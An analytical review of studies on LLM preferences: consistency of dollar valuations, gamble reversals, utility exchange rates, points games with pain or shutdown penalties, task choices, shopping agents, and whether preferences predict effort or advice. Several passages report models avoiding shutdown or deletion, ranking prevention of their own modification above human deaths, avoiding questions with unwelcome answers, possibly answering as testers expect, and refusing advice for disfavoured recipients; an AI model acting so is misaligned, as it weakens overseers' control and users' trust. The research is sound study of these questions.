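If a model's dollar figures measure value, they should agree with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, published in August 2026, tests this with two kinds of question about a user whose preferences the prompt describes. An item question asks for the most the user would pay for an item such as a flight. A pair question presents two flights with prices and asks how much the price of one would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

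Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $550 for another. If the flights cost $300 and $400, the user gains $100 from the first and $150 from the second. The second flight could cost $50 more and still be as good as the first, so the answer to the pair question should be +$50. This arithmetic assumes that an offer's utility is the value of the item minus its price, which economists call quasi-linear utility. It makes no assumption about how the features of a flight combine.

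*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* covers flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each, making nine groups of questions per model. The experimenters asked each of 300 questions 15 times, found the item values that best fit the average answers, and measured the typical remaining error.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
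| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The percentages are relative to the average listed price. For five of the models, sampling noise could not explain the errors in any of the nine groups. For Qwen, it could not explain the errors in four of them. This probably does not mean Qwen is more consistent, because its error on hotels was the largest of all, and noisier answers make a real contradiction harder to detect.

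The gap between hotels and the other domains is also weak evidence about hotels, because a fit with more free values leaves smaller errors. For each user, the fit for flights had 19 free values to match 38 average answers, while the fit for hotels had only three to match 23.

A direct comparison of the two kinds of question avoids this problem. Depending on the model, the answer to the pair question differed reliably from the answer implied by the item questions in 42% to 88% of the 48 pairs. In one to six of the 48, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers, so an agent shopping for the user would buy a different thing depending on how its designer had phrased the question. Answers to the pair questions were also inconsistent with each other. For three offers A, B and C, the answers for A versus B and B versus C should add up to the answer for A versus C, but for Claude Opus 4.8 they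 reliably did not in 66 of 96 comparisons.

Some of these failures may have reasonable causes. If a user can spend at most $500, the highest price they would pay may be $500 for both a good flight and an excellent one, even if they would give up $100 of savings for the excellent one. Quasi-linear utility rules out such limits. The experiment also used only one wording for each kind of question and had no people answer the same questions, so it doesn't show whether language models are less consistent than the users they stand in for. The results do suggest that developers should check the two kinds of answer against each other before combining them in one dataset.

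### Pricing one gamble and choosing another

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's choices between gambles can contradict the prices they put on them. The P-bet offers a high chance of a moderate prize, such as an 80% chance of $40, and the $-bet offers a low chance of a large prize, such as a 20% chance of $175. Many people choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. Far fewer make the opposite reversal. Psychologists often took this as evidence that people have no stable preferences and instead construct preferences to suit the question.

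O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the lopsided pattern doesn't require this. Imagine somebody who always slightly prefers the P-bet but makes errors, and makes more of them when setting prices. They choose the P-bet 90% of the time and price it higher 55% of the time. If the errors are independent, the combinations are:

| | Prices the P-bet higher | Prices the $-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the P-bet | 49.5% | 40.5% |
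| Chooses the $-bet | 5.5% | 4.5% |

The classic reversal occurs seven times as often as its opposite, although the preference never changes. Both figures are above 50%, as O'Donoghue and colleagues' condition for stable preferences requires. Experiments on people rarely test this condition because they pool individuals with different tastes. Language models are better suited to testing it because a researcher can ask the same model to choose between the bets and to price them hundreds of times. If the model chose the P-bet in 90% of runs but priced the $-bet higher in 80%, unbiased noise could not explain the contradiction.

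Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the errors are biased. An 80% chance of $40 is easy to compare with a sure amount because it is almost a sure amount itself. A 20% chance of $175 is harder to compare, and people who are unsure drift towards the middle of the range of prices on offer, which is too high for this gamble. The theory predicts that the reversals will disappear if people instead state what probability of winning a fixed prize would be as good as each gamble. In their experiments, the overall reversals did disappear.

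There is little evidence on language models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports that models show the same pattern as humans and suggests three possible causes. Being asked to choose may draw a model's attention to the probability of winning, while being asked for a price may draw it to the size of the prize. A model may also switch between several coherent ways of answering, or it may have learned the pattern from published examples. The experiment could not distinguish between these causes.

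Simple arithmetic could also explain a reversal. A model that prices bets by their average payoff will value the P-bet described above at $32 and the $-bet at $35. If it is also cautious when choosing, it will take the P-bet, producing a standard reversal without any shift of attention. Using pairs in which the P-bet has the higher average would rule out this explanation, because a model that prices by averages would then price the P-bet higher, in agreement with its cautious choice.

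Zhu and colleagues used both prices and choices to test Gemma 2 9B on the same family of gambles. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. In the price task, the model stated the most it would pay for each of many gambles. In the choice task, it picked one of two gambles, the experimenters replaced the rejected one with a new random gamble, and this continued for 3,000 rounds. Gambles that the model favours stay for more rounds, so the time spent on different gambles indicates its preferences.

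The map from choices had finer gradations than the map from prices, a contrast Zhu and colleagues call stark, but the maps would look different even for a consistent chooser. Under the choice rule they assume, time spent rises exponentially with utility, while a stated price need not. It would have been fairer to check how often the winner of a round also had the higher stated price.

For each map, they also looked for a direction in Gemma's internal activations that tracked it. The two directions were opposed in the first layer (a correlation of −0.63) and similar in layer 41 (0.64). Adding either direction to the activations made Gemma's choices between gambles bolder, and subtracting it made them more cautious. In this model, stated prices and choices evidently share some information about risk, but these results don't show how often the two conflict.

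### Exchange rates from fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues derive prices without mentioning payment. They fit utilities to forced choices between outcomes such as saving 10 or 1,000 lives in a given country, then draw a curve for each good X through the utilities of its quantities N:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

An exchange rate is the pair of quantities at which two goods have equal utility. Suppose the utility of N lives is a ln(N) + b, where a is 1 for both of two countries and b is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. One life in the first country then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten lives in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The exchange rate is therefore about ten lives in the second country to one in the first. Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly this rate for GPT-4o between the United States and Japan, and it became one of their best-known results.

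The logarithm makes the rate sensitive to small changes in a and b. If b for the first country were 3.0 instead of 2.3, the rate would be 20 to one. If a were 0.5 for both countries, with the original values of b, the rate would be 100 to one. Small differences in how often the model picks one option can therefore produce large differences in the implied worth of a life. The trade that the model supposedly accepts also never appears in its prompts, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring either country if asked outright.

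Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such rates hold during a task. Five models compared 50 outcomes in a neutral setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The experimenters fitted separate utilities for each setting.

The overall ranking barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but exchange rates varied considerably. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. In Claude's school essays, preventing a modification of the AI ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, compared with two regions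 in the video scripts and none in the other settings.

These rates measure a different quantity from Mazeika and colleagues'. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divide one outcome's utility by another's. A ratio of 2 means that one A is worth two Bs only if two Bs have twice the utility of one, which a logarithmic utility curve contradicts. The division also brings back the problem of small denominators. For Mistral Small 4, one pair in 20 had rates that differed by a factor of more than 155, which probably reflects utilities close to zero more than large changes in values. This problem affects the median much less.

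Dividing the largest of five estimates by the smallest also exaggerates the change, because noise alone would push that ratio above 1. The typical difference between two settings was a factor of 1.55. Noise is unlikely to explain all of it, though. In a companion experiment on preferences between countries, changing the setting significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes of temperature, which is the rate expected by chance.

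Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the setting changes what the model prefers or only its guess about what the reader of a Reddit post expects. In either case, a single published exchange rate describes only one setting. Researchers who report an exchange rate should fit it in several settings. They should also fit it separately on two halves of the data from the same setting, so that readers can see how much the rate varies when the setting does not change.

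## Choices that the model must act on

When a model picks a sure $40 over a gamble in an ordinary forced choice, nobody receives any money. Researchers have therefore built several kinds of task in which the choice has consequences, though these are more real in some tasks than in others.

| Design | What the model faces | What happens after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Described scenario | Two imagined jobs, one of which it would take | Nothing |
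| Points game with a stated penalty | Three points for an answer that supposedly leads to deletion | Nothing, because the penalty exists only in the prompt |
| Task to perform | Two tasks, one of which it must do | The model produces the chosen work |
| Agent with tools or a budget | A shop, a purchasing tool and a balance | A cart, file or balance changes, which can limit later choices |

When a model must act on its choice, the researcher should tell it the consequence before it chooses and then carry out that consequence. The log should record both the choice and the later behaviour, because a model can answer A and then start on B. A control version with the same options but no consequence shows whether the consequence affects the choice.

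The easiest consequence to verify for an agent is one that affects the rest of its run. Suppose an agent has $100 to buy office supplies and may first spend $40 on a 50% chance of $100. If it loses, it has only $60 left. If the supplies cost $90, refusing the gamble guarantees that the agent can buy them, so even a risk-seeking agent should refuse. The researcher therefore has to vary the cost of the supplies to separate a risk attitude from sensible planning.

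### Giving up points to avoid pain

Points games are modelled on experiments with animals. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* describes one in which hermit crabs received electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs left good shells at 17.7 volts on average and poor ones at 15 volts, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell.

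In the version for language models, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The experimenters tell it that its goal is to maximise points. They also tell it that picking 3 brings a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10. Picking 2 avoids the pain but earns one point less. The experimenters ran each intensity 50 times at temperature 1. When the prompt didn't mention pain, all nine models picked 3 every time.

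The switch point is the intensity at which a model takes the three points half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these answers:

| Stated pain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times it picked 3, out of 50 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The frequency passes 50% somewhere between 2 and 3. To locate the switch point more exactly, the experimenters fit a logistic curve:

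P(picks 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ × intensity)))

This equals one half when the intensity is −b₀/b₁. For the counts above, b₀ is about 8.0 and b₁ is −2.79, so the switch point is about 2.9. Hung uses the Spearman-Kärber method, which doesn't assume a curve shape and works better for models that never switch. It averages the midpoints between neighbouring intensities, weighting each midpoint by how far the frequency falls between the two intensities. The fall from 100% to 30% contributes 0.7 × 2.5, and the fall from 30% to zero contributes 0.3 × 3.5. Including the small changes at higher intensities, the result is again about 2.9.

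GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ also had a switch point on this scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus had none because they avoided the pain at every intensity. When the scale used words, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took them again when the pain was "excruciating", probably because it ranked the words' intensity incorrectly.

In the game, avoiding pain always means giving up one point. A closer parallel to the crabs would also vary the reward. If picking 3 earned ten points, a model that weighs pain against points should tolerate more pain before switching. A model that has only learned to avoid pain above a certain level should switch at the same pain level as before.

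### Threats of shutdown and deletion

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with outcomes that might matter to an AI system. In five versions of the game, picking 3 led to reduced computing capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 earned free time. The intensity ran from 0, at which the outcome would not happen, to 10. They tested eight models 50 times at each intensity and classified the 48 combinations of model and version.

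| Class | Pattern of choices | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | A large, smooth change in one direction | 1 (2.1%) |
| Threshold | A change in one direction that is abrupt or only moderately large | 4 (8.3%) |
| Weak | A statistically significant change that fails the tests above | 17 (35.4%) |
| None | No significant change, or a very small one | 26 (54.2%) |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the adaptive and threshold classes, 10.4% of combinations, as meaningfully coherent, and conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

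The 54.2% does not support that conclusion. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gave the same answer at every intensity of capability restriction. A model that always takes the three points is consistent and is also following the instruction to maximise points. The "none" class therefore shows only that the penalty had little measurable effect.

The 10.4% is probably too low, because a single small reversal excludes a combination from the coherent classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about pain would count as "weak" under these rules, since it never picked 3 at intensity 4 but picked it twice at intensity 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions was classed as weak even though it varied by the full 100 percentage points.

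In the shutdown and free-time games, GPT-4o seems to have responded more to the mention of shutdown or free time than to the stated amount. Its fitted curve for shutdown implies that it took the three points only about 10% of the time at intensity 0, when no shutdown would follow. The figure for free time was also about 10%, so GPT-4o apparently gave up a point in return for no free time.

A model may also doubt the threat. Suppose it would give up at most c points to avoid certain deletion and thinks the threat is real with probability q. It should give up one point only if q × c is greater than 1. If q is 1%, it should pick 2 only if it considers deletion worse than losing 100 points. A model that takes the points may therefore be indifferent to deletion, or it may not believe that a number game can delete it.

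Mikaelson and colleagues considered another explanation, that a model avoids shutdown only to earn more points later. To remove that reason, they added a sentence saying that this was the final round. They report that the resulting changes did not fit pure point-maximising, but they ran each intensity only ten times, so each frequency has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

### Tasks the model has to perform

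Wang and colleagues replaced stated penalties with actual work. The model wrote A or B on the first line of its reply and then started on the task it had chosen. Wang and colleagues ran three experiments on 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4.

**Short or long.** In the first experiment, the model chose between n and 2n items of the same task. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Most lists ran from 5 or 10 items up to 80 or 160. For each model and task, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve:

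P(chooses the shorter list) = σ(a + b × log₂ T)

T is the number of tokens that the shorter list takes to complete, including any reasoning. The gap is the average height of the curve for tedious tasks minus the average for creative ones, both taken over the model's usual range of lengths. A model that chose the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones would have a gap of 0.3.

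Models usually chose the shorter list more often when the task was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between capability and the gap was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that never do. A general preference for saving tokens cannot explain the gap, because the comparison holds output length fixed.

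However, the gap might arise because models try to avoid mistakes. They had to answer without showing any working, and only the tedious tasks have right answers. If a model gets 1% of temperatures wrong, it has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 but only a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160, so choosing the shorter list would be a reasonable way to deliver correct work. Comparing the gap with each model's error rate would help test this explanation.

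**Questions to answer.** The second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, 180 of them from Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. To make these, Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that each text might answer. The models' free writing varied little, with 336 of 400 essays labelled "contemplative".

To score the questions, Wang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model with a constant, α, for position bias:

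log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = u(A) − u(B) + α

A is the option listed first, and a positive α means the model favours it. Among models that never reason, the average size of α was 230 Elo points for the questions and 417 for the work tasks described below. Among models that can reason, it was about 100 for both.

Leisure questions came first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points, followed by requests to explain a concept and requests for troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments scored low for all 20 models.

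The "leisure" tasks that the models chose were not clearly leisure. In one example, an essay about fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special, which is an ordinary request for an explanation. Because of how the questions were made, they also call for text that models already tend to write. A model may therefore choose them because they are easy to answer, not because it prefers leisure to work.

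Wang and colleagues also had the models label 514 questions for 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The table shows four of these effects as win rates against an otherwise similar question with the lowest level of the feature.

| Feature at its highest level | Effect in Elo points | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | −463 | 6.5% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
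| Risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| How helpful an answer could be | +204 | 76% |

They call the −310 "covert sycophancy", meaning that the models answer something else to avoid telling people what they do not want to hear. The aversion appeared in all 20 models, and it remained when the labels came from a majority of models instead of the model making the choice. But the name implies a motive, and the models may also avoid questions with unwelcome answers because those questions are harder to answer well or more likely to hurt somebody. It would be more informative to compare matched questions, such as requests for an opinion on a good poem and on a bad one, and to check whether the model is honest when it has to answer.

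**Work tasks.** The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic assignments from different occupations. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work, and avoided real estate, retail and finance. They agreed with each other less about these tasks than about questions. The median rank correlation between models was 0.53 across sectors, compared with 0.79 across question categories. In both experiments, more capable models had stronger preferences.

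According to the prompt, some tasks came with reference files that the model would receive later, but the model had to begin immediately. A model might therefore avoid tasks that it could not start without the files. If some sectors depend on files more than others, this avoidance could look like a preference between occupations.

### Does having to do the work make the choice sincere?

Wang and colleagues describe their design as incentive-compatible, meaning that a chooser does best by choosing what it really prefers. The argument is simple for people, since someone who hates sorting words but picks the longer list has to spend more time sorting.

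The same argument works for a language model only if the model is better or worse off depending on which task it gets. The model's choice does determine its task. Even in the GDPval experiment, where the experimenters cut off the work after 300 tokens, the models did not know about the cutoff when they chose. But the experiment is meant partly to find out whether a model is better or worse off doing one task instead of another, so the experimenters cannot assume that it is.

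Nothing in how a language model works gives it an obvious reason to avoid effort. Given the same amount of preceding text, producing a token takes about the same computation in a sorted list as in a metaphor. The model does not tire, and it gives up no other activity by writing for longer. Training may have penalised long answers, which would make a model tend to avoid them, but that tendency could appear just as well in a hypothetical choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that token counts are only a proxy for effort.

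Their data also show that a model can choose largely by the order of the options even when it has to do the work. Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 points on the work tasks, so it favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1 when the tasks were equally attractive. If the second task had been 600 points better, the model would still have chosen it only 11% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested only choices where the model had to do the work. A direct test of the effect of this requirement would give the same models the same pairs with and without it. If the choices were the same, the requirement would add nothing to an ordinary forced choice. If they differed, the researcher would know that the prospect of doing the work affects the choices, but not why.

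The most plausible alternative to preference is that a model trained to give good answers chooses whichever task it predicts it will do well. This would explain much of the tendency to choose explanations, technical work and short lists of conversions. Wang and colleagues object that models preferred explaining concepts to troubleshooting, although developers train them heavily on coding. But a model can explain a concept completely in one reply, while troubleshooting usually requires details that the user has not given. Researchers could separate the two explanations by grading the model's work on every task, including the ones it rejected, and testing whether preferences remain among tasks that it does equally well.

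### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. Several system cards include tests of task preferences. *Task Preferences* summarises the results for Claude Mythos Preview, which chose between pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. Across all the Claude models tested, the best predictors of choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty, and it was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that call for autonomy.

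A preference for complex work suggests that models don't simply pick the tasks they are most confident of doing well, but the evidence is weak because a capable model may expect to succeed at nearly everything on the list. The importance of helpfulness and harmlessness is less surprising, since Anthropic trains its models for both.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again tests task preferences and also asks the model to trade helpfulness against changes intended to improve its welfare. Mythos 5.1 chose the welfare changes less often than most earlier models did. By contrast, the earlier card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model was more willing than recent models to give up helpfulness for such changes. Unlike its predecessors, Sonnet 5 also showed no aversion to tasks presented coldly or with contempt. Results from one Claude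 model therefore do not reliably predict results from the next, even when the same developer tests both.

Mythos 5.1 often wrote that its positive answers might be due only to its training. The same doubt applies to its choices between tasks, since training shapes those too.

### An agent in a shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to study how agents choose products. They showed the agent a page with eight products in two rows of four and told it to choose one suitable for a typical person and add it to the cart with a purchasing tool. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, such as staplers and toothpaste, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because these changes were random, differences in purchases can be attributed to them rather than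 to product quality.

They fitted a logit model in which a product's utility depends on these features, on its row and column, and on a constant for that product. The table uses their estimates to show how the purchase rate changes for a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, if the other seven products stay the same.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
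|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The agents favoured lower prices and higher ratings, but position also strongly affected their choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, placing an item in the top row raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right.

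Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove their position bias, and neither did replacing the page with a plain text list. An instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price but left some of the bias. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the favoured row changed from the bottom to the top, so a correction estimated on the preview could have increased the bias in the release.

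Allouah and colleagues chose a realistic action, but its consequences are limited because no money changes hands and the agent has no balance that a bad purchase would reduce. The results are best read as the defaults an agent would bring to shopping for a stranger. They do not show what the model would want for itself, if there is a fact about that.

### Other reasons for an agent's choice

An agent that buys the more expensive of two identical staplers may have missed the price. Allouah and colleagues checked for this with pages on which one product was slightly cheaper or better rated than otherwise identical alternatives. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheapest product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. Errors were rarer with larger discounts and newer models, but Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to choose a product rated 0.1 stars higher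 in 28.7% of trials.

The fitted model's estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 imply that, with eight otherwise identical products, the agent should choose the better-rated one less than 20% of the time, but it did so 71% of the time. The agent evidently chooses more consistently when only one feature differs than when everything on the page varies at once. Sensitivities estimated from pages where many features vary therefore do not carry over to simple comparisons.

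Agents also fill gaps in their instructions. An agent asked to shop for a typical person may choose a popular product because it is a safe guess about a stranger's taste. In their experiment with lists, Wang and colleagues told models only to pick a task and complete it, so a model could have inferred that the user would welcome more metaphors. Researchers can test for this by stating the goal in some runs, for example by adding that both lists would be equally useful.

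Failed tool calls can also look like choices. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a terminal and web access, weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often had trouble using the tools and stopped early. In a log of session lengths alone, this would look like a lack of interest. Runs with failed calls need their own category, just as malformed answers do in a forced choice.

Finally, a model may recognise the task as a test and choose what it infers the testers want to see. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a threat to their results because their models had to do the work and most of the choices had no obviously right answer. That reasoning is convincing for a choice between crossword clues and more crossword clues, but less so for obscene questions or threats of deletion, where training to be a good assistant makes the expected response fairly clear. Researchers can estimate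 the effect by telling the model in some runs that it is being tested, and in others presenting the same options in a more realistic setting.

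## Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

Suppose a model chooses a sure $40 over a gamble in a forced choice. Someone planning to let it manage a budget will want to know whether it will be equally cautious in that role. Finding out requires measuring both its stated preferences and its behaviour, and comparing the two is informative only under certain conditions.

Stated preferences and behaviour need to be measured in separate sessions, because within one session a model can read its own earlier answers. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about how they intended to behave and then observed them in four tasks, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In a sycophancy task based on Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.47 in the same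 conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. The models' questionnaire answers were similar in both conditions, but their behaviour was uncorrelated across the two, so in the same conversation they had apparently been following the questionnaire they had just completed. In a test of honesty about confidence, the correlation between intention and behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when the conversations were separate.

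The task also has to stay the same while the preference varies, since a model may write better essays than translations regardless of the reward. A control has to show that the behaviour can change. If no prompt improved a model's essays, a reward's failure to improve them would not be evidence about the model's preferences.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman met all these conditions. They started from the coherent rankings of outcomes they had fitted for seven models. DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of animals, for example, ran from saving 60 humans to saving one jellyfish. For each comparison, they took one outcome from the top third of a model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. The model then did the same writing task twice, in separate prompts that described a competition. In one prompt, a sponsor would fund the higher-ranked outcome if the text won, and in the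 other, the sponsor would fund the lower-ranked one.

The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the rewards. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first version named in each row, excluding ties.

| Difference between the prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
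|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward, against low-ranked reward | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked reward, against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Plea to try hard, against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or equivalent) | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful result, against no stated result | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

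The preferred reward made no detectable difference overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea improved the writing in 25 of them. Widening the utility gap between the two rewards did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models had room to improve, because the plea easily beat the hospital prompt that the preferred rewards failed to beat.

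### What the null result excludes

This is strong evidence against a large average effect. The judges declared a tie in 54% of the comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked rewards, so even at the top of the interval, the preferred reward would have produced the better text in about 25% of all comparisons and the worse text in about 21%.

The evidence about any single model is weaker. Each combination of model and task had about 138 comparisons that weren't ties. With the correction for testing 28 combinations, a combination needed a win rate of roughly 63% to count as positive. The "world-class" prompt had a clear effect on average but met this threshold in only 10 combinations, so a moderate effect of rewards on one or two models could have gone unnoticed.

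The controls show that quality can change, but not that a promised reward can change it. The plea and the "world-class" prompt are instructions about how to write. The plea also made essays 17 words longer and failure reports 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts, so some of the 76.8% may be due to length. The harmful consequences are closer to a reward, and they lowered quality. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. They removed outright refusals, but some of the remaining poor texts may have been half-hearted compliance, written without weighing the consequence.

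The models also had little reason to believe in the reward. A good essay has no obvious way of saving 60 lives, and the prompt then told the model to focus only on the topic. In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes were good, such as saving a single person, so a writer might try as hard for them as for the high-ranked ones. The fourth domain, government policies, avoids this problem because its lists ended with policies the models disliked, such as a national ban on abortion. A larger gap in utility made no significant difference there either.

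Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, because they do not motivate the models. Their experiment is evidence against one danger, that a model will quietly do better work for causes it favours. They did not test whether a model's preferences affect what it recommends or refuses to do.

### Advice, refusals and effort

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested those other channels. They measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then observed three kinds of behaviour in new sessions.

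When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their earlier preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models had to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused to give donation advice more often when it involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The third was task performance. The models answered yes/no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they favoured the recipient, two showed no relationship, and one showed signs of the opposite pattern. The effects were tiny. In one of the two models that did better for favoured recipients, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. Refusals were also mixed. Two models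 never refused, one refused more for recipients it disliked, one refused more for recipients it liked, and one showed no significant pattern.

Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks with tools, including hacking challenges, on behalf of their five most and five least preferred recipients. They found no significant differences but warn that the test could have missed small ones. The easier set had 53 tasks, each run five times per recipient, which gives 1,325 runs for each group of five. If a model succeeded in 70% of runs, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be at least 1.8 percentage points, three times the effect on the reading questions.

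Advice probably follows preferences more closely because "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" both require the model to rank the recipients. Asking the models to rank 36 recipients directly gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with the paired preference questions, and the recommendations agreed with those questions slightly better. The prompt for paired advice also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues admit may have invited the models to use their own preferences. The advice result could therefore count as a reliability check on the preference measure. It still matters in practice because users who ask for advice receive the model's ranking without knowing it.

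Effort is different because the recipient doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. A preference would affect accuracy only if the model worked less carefully for causes it ranked low, and its training rewards good answers whoever benefits. Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may suppress preferences that would otherwise show. They also suggest that the preferences may be learned associations that are enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to affect how carefully the model works.

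A simpler possible explanation for the refusals is that controversy both lowers an organisation's ranking and makes a model more likely to refuse to give advice, without the low ranking causing the refusal. The stated reasons are consistent with this. For three of the models, 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least preferred quarter of recipients cited neutrality, compared with 1% to 2% for the most preferred quarter. Comparing equally controversial recipients that a model ranks differently would help to show whether controversy or preference explains the refusals.

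### Principles and scenarios

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 questions about general principles, asked models each one in ten paraphrases, and then presented specific scenarios in which each option followed one of two competing principles. Their simplest measure is the absolute difference between how often a model endorses a principle and how often its choices follow it. This difference averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On questions about risk, it averaged 0.47 and 0.26, respectively. They excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its answers about principles were neutral. Neutral answers also complicated the comparisons in *Mind the Gap*.

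Some of this difference is noise. Two samples of ten answers from a model that picks each side half the time would differ by about 0.18 on average. Some also comes from how Gu and colleagues match principles to scenarios. In one case, GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had an autonomous car swerve to hit one person instead of five, but not to hit two people instead of five. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation, although the stated principle did not cover sacrificing two.

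The more basic objection is Wang and colleagues' point that these scenarios have no consequences, so the experiment only compares general statements with specific ones. It can show that general statements predict specific ones poorly, which is useful to anyone who writes prompts, but not that statements predict behaviour poorly.

One example suggests that models can fail to identify what drives their decisions. In the dating scenarios, GPT chose the more attractive partner when playing a man and the better-paid partner when playing a woman, with everything else the same. Its explanation of the second choice cited compatibility and did not mention gender. A single explanation is weak evidence, but other experiments have tested this more systematically.

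### The reasons models give

Yamin and colleagues used their medical cases to test whether stated preferences predict behaviour. The models could classify a patient as ill or not ill, or defer the decision. In response to separate prompts, the models rated how bad a missed case and a deferral were relative to a false alarm.

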